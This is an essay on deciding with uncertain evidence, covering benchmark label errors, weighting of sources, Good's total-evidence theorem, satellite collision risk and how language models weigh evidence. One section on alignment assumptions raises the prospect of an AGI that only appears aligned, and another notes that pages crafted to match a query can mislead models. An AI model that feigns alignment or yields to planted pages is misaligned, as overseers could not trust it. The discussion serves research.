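Developers usually score AI systems against labels, the answers somebody has recorded as correct. Suppose 6% of the labels in a test are wrong, and a system answers every question correctly with 100% confidence. It scores 94%, so it appears overconfident by six points, with an ECE of 0.06 and a Brier score of 0.06. If it gave the same answers with 94% confidence, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.0564. A proper scoring rule rewards an honest probability that the answer will match the label, which is not always the probability that the answer is true.

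The effect is similar for less perfect systems. On yes-or-no questions, a system that is right with probability a, scored on labels of which a share e are wrong, has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

if the two kinds of error are independent. With a = 0.9 and e = 0.06 this is 0.852, so a system that is rightly 90% confident looks almost five points overconfident. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were 88% confident on average and scored 79%. For a system that is rightly 88% confident to score 79% on such questions, about 12% of the labels would have to be wrong. Label errors could not explain why the same models were underconfident on easy questions, because they would have made the models look more confident than they should be there too.

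Mistakes in the labels raise the score of a system that shares them. If six of every hundred labels were wrong, a model that had learned the labelers' misconceptions but otherwise answered correctly would score 100%, while a system that was always right would score 94%.

Errors of this kind occur in real tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which is widely used to measure whether models can fix faults in real software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI audited some of the programs that check the models' solutions and found that many of them rejected correct solutions.

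People can find label errors without an infallible answer key. When a model's answer and a label disagree, they can examine the reasons for each and may reach a conclusion that is better supported than either was. But if they re-examine only the answers marked wrong, they will find the label errors that lowered the model's score and miss those that raised it. A fair audit therefore also has to check a sample of the answers marked right.

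## Whether to decide on the least uncertain evidence

Settling a conflict between a model and its answer key by asking which has better support is one case of a more general argument about decisions:

1. No evidence is certain.
2. People have to decide anyway, because suspending judgement also has consequences.
3. Some evidence is less uncertain than the rest.
4. So people must decide on the least uncertain evidence they have.

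The sceptical arguments support the first premise for nearly every practical question, even if "I exist" is an exception. The householder who suspects lead in the water illustrates the second premise. They can put off forming an opinion, but in the meantime they will either drink the water or not. This shows only that people have to act, and someone can act on a claim without believing it.

The conclusion is less clear, because people usually have several pieces of evidence and the argument leaves open what to do with the weaker ones. It could be advice to:

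- use only the best source and ignore the others;
- weigh every source by its reliability; or
- act only when the best available evidence is good enough for what is at stake.

### Older relatives of the argument

Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BCE, defended a similar position against the Stoics. The Stoics held that some sense impressions are so clear that they cannot be false, and that without them people would have no basis for action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), he replied that persuasive impressions are enough. A person can check whether an impression agrees with their other impressions, and whether conditions such as poor light make it suspect. Each check it passes adds confidence, and important matters deserve more checks, though no number of checks rules out error. It is unclear whether Carneades believed this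 or only wanted to show that the Stoics had not ruled it out. His followers disagreed about whether a wise person would believe a persuasive impression or merely act on it.

In the late seventeenth century, John Locke argued for the second premise on the grounds that someone who refused to eat without proof that the food would nourish them would starve. Locke wanted people to match their assent to the evidence, which for testimony includes the number of witnesses, their honesty and their skill. David Hume likewise held that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence and, when experience supports both sides, subtracts the weaker side from the stronger. Both recommended weighing evidence rather than picking out the best piece.

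Bishop Joseph Butler came closer to the argument's conclusion in 1736. He wrote that an infinite mind would see everything as certainly true or certainly false, but that to people "probability is the very guide of life". Where better evidence is unavailable, he argued, even the slightest balance in favour of one side settles the question.

Theologians and lawyers often required more than a slight balance of probability. Around 1400 the French philosopher Jean Gerson used the term "moral certainty" for a probability short of absolute certainty but high enough to act on. Lawyers later connected it with proof beyond reasonable doubt, although the phrase can also suggest a juror's gut feeling, which may rest on little evidence. Some Catholic theologians required less. Under a doctrine that Bartolomé de Medina formulated in 1577, people who are unsure whether an act is permissible may follow a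 respectable opinion that it is, even if the opposite opinion is more probable. Medina's followers could therefore accept all three premises and reject the conclusion.

### Testing "use only the best source"

Suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time says that the stamp is in the yellow case, while three others, each right 75% of the time, say that it is in the white one. Nothing else favours either case. The best witness's report multiplies the odds on yellow by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each of the other reports multiplies the odds on white by 0.75/0.25 = 3, so together they multiply those odds by 27 if the witnesses make their mistakes independently. The odds are then 27 to 9, or 3 to 1, in favour of white. Someone who listened only to the best witness would be 90% confident in the yellow case and, in situations like this, wrong three times in four.

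(Hume's subtraction is exactly right for independent witnesses who are equally reliable. Three against one gives the same odds as two against none.)

Measurements behave in a similar way. Suppose a laboratory measures the lead in the householder's water with a standard error, or typical error, of 1 microgram per litre, and a home kit does so with a standard error of 2. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and the errors are independent. If the laboratory's figure gets weight w and the kit's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined figure (its average squared error) is

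w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 2².

The variance of the weighted average is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1 divided by that measurement's variance, a rule known as inverse-variance weighting. The laboratory's measurement has a variance of 1 and the kit's has a variance of 4, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the laboratory reports 10 and the kit 15, the best estimate is 11. Its variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the laboratory's alone, even though the kit is much noisier.

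The kit should get zero weight only if its errors have a correlation of exactly 0.5 with the laboratory's. Its reading is then equivalent to the laboratory's figure with unrelated noise added, so it adds no information. At a higher correlation the kit is useful again, but with a negative weight, because a kit reading above the laboratory's suggests that the laboratory's is also too high. If the correlation is 0.8, the best weights are 4/3 for the laboratory and −1/3 for the kit, and the variance is back to 0.8.

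Bias can make the wrong source look like the best one. Suppose the laboratory's instrument reads 3 micrograms too high on average. Its average squared error is 3² + 1² = 10, against 4 for the kit, but anyone who judges by spread will prefer it because its readings agree closely. Averaging 100 readings reduces the standard error to 0.1 but leaves the result about 3 micrograms too high. A language model that gives the wrong answer "Sydney" every time is also consistent but biased.

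Ignoring weaker sources can still be sensible when nobody knows how weak they are. If the kit's standard error is really 4, giving it a weight of 0.2 raises the variance to 0.64 + 0.04 × 16 = 1.28, worse than using the laboratory alone. As a general rule, though, using only the best source discards information, and the argument is much more plausible as advice to draw the least uncertain conclusion possible from all the evidence.

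### How good is good enough?

Weighing the evidence gives the householder a credence, but the decision also depends on the possible losses. Suppose a filter costs $50 and the householder counts drinking leaded water as a loss of $200. With a credence p in lead, the expected loss from drinking unfiltered water is $200p, so the filter is worth buying if p is above 0.25. The householder's credence before using the test strip was 0.3, which is high enough that they should buy the filter even though the water is probably fine.

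Someone who insisted on moral certainty of lead before spending any money would be treating inaction as harmless. Requiring lead to be more likely than not would also be a mistake here, since it is probably absent. Butler likewise noted that sensible people often act on chances well below one half. Weighing every source is therefore compatible with considering the stakes, because the evidence determines the credence and the stakes determine how high it must be to justify acting.

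### The case for using everything

Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence says that people estimating a probability should use all the evidence they have. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why they should. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the problem back to Hosiasson, a Polish logician who wrote about it in 1931, and gives an example from her work. A card from an ordinary pack lies face down, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. A closer look reveals a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so we still need to explain why 1/5 is the better guide.

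I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a theorem about what people can expect to gain from evidence. Write u(j, i) for the benefit of action j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. Someone who acts at once can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × u(j, i),

the value of the single best action. Someone who first makes a free observation, with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, can choose a different action after each result and can expect

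Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) × u(j, i).

After any result, the best action is at least as good as the one the person would have taken without looking. Looking is therefore at least as good on average, and it is better unless one action is best whatever the result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. If each US state gets the tax scheme that produces the highest income there, total income cannot be lower than under one scheme for the whole country.

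In the householder's case, the observation is the result of the test strip. Buying the filter without testing costs $50. The strip has a 0.25 chance of turning blue, which would raise the credence in lead to 0.9 and make the filter worth buying. Otherwise the credence falls to 0.1, and drinking the water has an expected loss of $20. The expected cost with the strip is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 20 = $27.50, so the householder should be willing to pay up to the difference, $22.50, for the strip.

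The theorem is about gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap's principle is about evidence people already have. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and takes almost no effort. A more serious worry is that the proof assumes people learn an observation's result for certain, which contradicts the first premise of the argument. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves the same result without this assumption, for people who learn from uncertain evidence by Jeffrey's rule.

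### The case for leaving evidence out

Good's theorem covers only free evidence, meaning evidence that can be gathered without spending money or time or giving up other opportunities. Having an accountant check a tax return takes time and money, so nobody has to consult every accountant in town before filing one.

Even free evidence can mislead people who count it twice. Suppose the three weaker witnesses in the stamp puzzle all repeat what one of them saw. Together, their reports then contribute a factor of 3 instead of 27, so the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of yellow. Someone who treated the reports as independent would open the wrong case three times in four.

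Manipulation has a similar effect. Suppose a filter maker runs 20 trials, each with a 75% chance of correctly showing whether the filter works, and shows customers three favourable ones. A customer who thinks these were the only trials will multiply the odds that the filter works by 27. But a useless filter has a 91% chance of producing at least three favourable trials in 20, and a good one will almost certainly do so. If the maker shows three favourable trials whenever it can, the correct factor is only about 1.1.

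The best remedy for both problems is more evidence about where the testimony came from and who selected it. People who cannot get that evidence may do better to discard the testimony. People may also have reason to avoid evidence they expect to handle badly, as when a juror would rather not see a gruesome photograph. Good's proof does not apply to them, because it assumes that people know they will update correctly.

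Fairness is another reason for leaving evidence out. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* defends the requirement with Good's proof but also considers an apparent conflict with rules against discrimination. An employer may have to ignore an applicant's sex even when it would improve a prediction. Such a rule has a moral purpose, so it does not show that ignoring the information makes the prediction more accurate.

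Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the evidence is free and the person updates on it by Bayes' rule. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. At a glance, a person can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it is at 53, the person can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these three are even, so the evidence favours "even", although 53 is odd. The same happens at every position, so a glance always favours the wrong answer. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the number is odd, another pays $1 if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. A person who looks will buy the losing ticket, while a person who doesn't will buy neither. The person knows this beforehand, so it is better not to look.

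The example depends on the disputed assumption that people can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. Someone who knew that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53. The example is therefore a weak reason to ignore evidence in everyday life, where costs, double counting and manipulation are much more common problems.

### Ranking evidence that is itself uncertain

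To follow the argument, a person has to judge which evidence is least uncertain. That judgement is also uncertain, which seems to start a regress. Dorst argues in *Evidence* that people can still use evidence as a guide when they are unsure what it supports.

In Dorst's example, a person looks at two spoons and is fairly confident that the top one is longer. An equally good judge has seen the same spoons and is not confident. On learning this, the person should become less confident. But someone who was certain how strongly the evidence supported the claim would conclude that the other judge was mistaken and ignore the disagreement. Taking the disagreement seriously therefore requires having some doubt about what the evidence supports and letting that doubt affect one's opinion about the spoons.

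It is surprisingly hard to state a rule that allows both. Dorst shows that one obvious rule, adopting whatever confidence one learns that the evidence supports, is consistent only for people who have no doubt about what their evidence supports. Dorst proposes a weaker condition called Trust. Roughly, a person who learns that the evidence supports at least 70% confidence in a claim should be at least 70% confident in it. Dorst argues that free evidence is always worth using if and only if Trust holds. Trust fails in the unmarked clock case, because learning that the evidence favours "odd" would reveal that the number is even.

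So the third premise holds if claims with more apparent support are more often true, even if the ranking of the evidence is uncertain. In many fields, people can test for this pattern by comparing past judgements with outcomes.

### Probability and the weight of evidence

Two people can both give a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads on its next toss, even if one knows nothing about the coin and the other has seen a million tosses, half of them heads. John Maynard Keynes used the word "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New relevant evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

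Keynes later wrote something close to the argument's conclusion. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) quotes his remark that it would be foolish "to attach great weight to matters which are very uncertain", and his explanation that he did not mean "very improbable". Yet Keynes admitted he was perplexed about how the weight of evidence should affect decisions, including whether to prefer the better-supported of two equal probabilities.

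Karl Popper treated the coin as a paradox, since a million tosses seem to leave the probability unchanged. Peden (2018) answers him in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* by measuring weight through imprecision. On an approach like this, the tosses might narrow a range of probabilities from 0.1–0.9 to 0.499–0.501. Good's theorem suggests a further answer, which is that weight affects how much it is worth to watch another toss before betting, as in the $10 guessing game.

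### Why poor data can make a collision look unlikely

Satellite operators have found that the difference between probability and weight can be dangerous. They use tracking data to calculate the probability that two objects will collide, and move a satellite if the figure is too high. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, show that poor data can make this figure misleadingly low. Suppose the data put two satellites on a direct collision course. If R is their combined radius and S is the standard error of their estimated separation in each direction, the usual calculation gives

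P(collision) = 1 − exp(−R² / 2S²).

This is 39% when S equals R and 0.5% when S is ten times R. An operator with data that poor will always calculate at least a 99.5% chance of safety, even if the satellites are about to collide. Engineers call this probability dilution.

A low threshold for action does not solve the problem. A NASA team treated any probability above 0.044% as high risk. Once S is more than about 34 times R, no tracking result can produce a probability that high. For objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is an uncertainty of about 170 metres, and uncertainties of hundreds of metres are normal. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,000 simulated predictions for a direct hit, with S ten times R. In 2% of them, the calculated probability was below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing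 a case. An operator who expected this threshold to miss one such collision in 10,000 would miss one in 50.

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a general theorem. Whatever the true value of an unknown quantity, any ordinary method that spreads probability over its possible values will almost always give a high probability to some false claim about it. They prove this by drawing a circle around the true value, so small that the method almost always gives its inside a tiny probability. The claim that the value lies outside the circle is false, yet it almost always gets a probability close to 1.

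They conclude that probabilities are the wrong way to represent a lack of knowledge. They propose drawing a region of uncertainty around each satellite's estimated position and moving a satellite whenever two regions overlap. The regions grow when the data is worse, so operators move their satellites more often rather than less.

Commenters on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* saw no paradox. Satellites are tiny compared with the space around them, so a collision really is unlikely when an operator knows little about where two of them are. The theorem's false claim also seemed harmless to them, because before a shot nobody would expect the bullet to land inside one particular tiny circle.

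Both sides can be right about the numbers because they consider different groups of cases. Suppose operators calculate a collision probability of 0.5% for each of 10,000 close approaches, and 50 of these end in collisions. The figures are perfectly calibrated, but an operator who moves a satellite only when the probability is above 1% will not act on any of the 50. Like the lazy forecaster's constant figure, 0.5% is correct on average but does not show which satellites are in danger.

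An operator can respond to this while still using probability. A 0.5% chance of losing a satellite worth $100 million is an expected loss of $500,000, which may justify moving it. Better tracking may show that the move is unnecessary. This response works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the usual calculation gives a proper Bayesian probability only with a suitable prior, such as one that treats every possible separation as equally likely.

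Researchers also disagree about what the theorem explains. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that probability dilution and false confidence are separate problems. It cites a simulation of two satellites that would only just touch. The simulation used a confidence distribution, an alternative to ordinary probability, and the average confidence in a collision stayed near 0.5 however poor the data were.

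### Evidence that supports no single number

Some evidence may be too vague to support any particular credence. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who weigh ambiguous and conflicting considerations often have no reason to prefer a credence of 0.3 to one of 0.2 or 0.4, and that calling one of these a "best guess" adds precision that the evidence lacks. On this view, a range represents their imprecise credence better than a single number does. If the householder's credence that the water contains lead spans 0.1 to 0.6, buying the filter makes sense at some values in that range but not at others, so even the least uncertain evidence available doesn't settle the decision.

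People often reply by repeating the second premise. They argue that the householder will either buy the filter or not, and so has to treat the credence as above or below 0.25. But a person can pick an option without believing it is the better one, so the need to act does not show that a precise credence exists.

Another problem with imprecise credences is that Good's theorem no longer holds for them under plausible decision rules, as *Can free evidence be bad* shows. For example, suppose a ticket costs 45 cents and pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, an expected gain of 5 cents. A cautious person, who judges each option by its worst case, has a credence of anything from 0.1 to 0.6 that the water contains lead. A friend who knows whether it does writes the true answer, "lead" or "no lead", on the heads side of the coin and the false answer on the tails side. If the coin lands with "lead" showing,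 it has landed heads only if there is lead, so the person's credence in heads changes from exactly 0.5 to anything from 0.1 to 0.6. If "no lead" is showing, it becomes anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The person will now refuse the ticket either way, and so would have done better to decide before looking at the coin.

This shows at least that imprecise credences and worst-case reasoning do not combine well. Supporters of imprecise credences could use another decision rule, but they would still need a way to choose when the evidence favours no option.

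### Choosing assumptions by the cost of error

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, advises alignment researchers to choose the assumptions least likely to make them trust a plan that will fail. Alignment is the problem of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose abilities are as general as a person's, so that it acts in line with human interests. Because of the problem of the criterion, researchers have to assume some things they cannot verify. Worley favors cautious assumptions because wrongly rejecting a good plan causes a delay, while wrongly trusting a bad one may cause a catastrophe.

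One such assumption concerns whether moral facts exist. An AGI that assumed they do might adopt a false moral rule and override people's wishes with it, while one that assumed they don't might miss something important. Worley prefers an AGI that leaves the question open, because it could still change course as it learned more.

Worley recommends planning for an AGI that has a mind, even though this carries more risk if the assumption is false. Assuming that an AGI would not have a mind seems safer, because methods that work only on its algorithms and behaviour should work either way. But Worley expects those methods to fail because of Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a measure of success to stop matching actual success when people optimize for it. In colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to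 breed. Developers who select whatever looks aligned could similarly end up with an AGI that only looks aligned.

That last step depends on an estimate of which methods are likely to work, so Worley still relies on uncertain evidence. Choosing between assumptions requires some idea of how likely each is to be false, as well as how much harm the error would do. Suppose one assumption has a 1% chance of being false and would cause a loss of 100 if it were, while another has a 50% chance and would cause a loss of 10. The expected losses are 1 and 5, so the second assumption is riskier even though an error would do less harm. Goodhart's curse may also affect methods that engage with an AGI's mind, since developers would still have to judge from the outside whether the methods had worked.

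### How language models treat their evidence

A language model that can search the web or ask questions has to decide whether the evidence it has is good enough to answer. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to make this judgement with a method called SuffiCE. They gave a model the same question with different subsets of the evidence and sampled ten answers for each subset. They then trained the model's confidence before answering to match the share of right answers. They measured this confidence as the probability the model gave to "answer now" rather than "seek more information".

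They tested four models on two sets of medical diagnoses and on questions that require combining facts from three paragraphs. They scored confidence against the success rate instead of against single answers. Training with SuffiCE lowered the models' Brier scores by 20% to 60%. Much of this gain came from correcting the models' general overconfidence or underconfidence. Compared with a simple correction for that, SuffiCE improved the score by 5% to 28%.

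Before training, confidence tended to rise with the amount of evidence, whether or not the new evidence helped. In some of the three-paragraph questions, each paragraph supplies a fact needed to use the next. With only the first two, an untrained model almost never answered correctly (6% of the time), but its confidence was 0.71. After training it was 0.16. One of the medical cases, a newborn with a rare bowel disease, shows both the improvement and its limits:

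| Evidence shown | Share of right answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The X-ray suggests a blockage, but only the biopsy identifies its cause. After training, the model's confidence rises sharply when it receives the biopsy result, as it should, but it is still far too high when the model has only the patient's history.

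A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the success rates of another model, Kimi K2.6, predicted them about as well as Kimi did, so a model does not need special access to itself to make these judgements. Li, Shung and Stadie chose the evidence for each question in advance, so they did not test whether a model would find the decisive item on its own.

They also did not study sources that contradict one another. Wan, Wallace and Klein did in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), using controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that supported opposite answers. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Relevance is a poor substitute for reliability, since anyone who wants to mislead a model can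 write a page that closely matches the question.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what models do when a document conflicts with what they already know. When the document contained an error, models of that period gave up their own correct answer for the false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false claim was further from the truth, and more often when their token probabilities showed low confidence in their original answer. A model that weighs evidence by its reliability should show both tendencies, but these models gave the documents too much weight.
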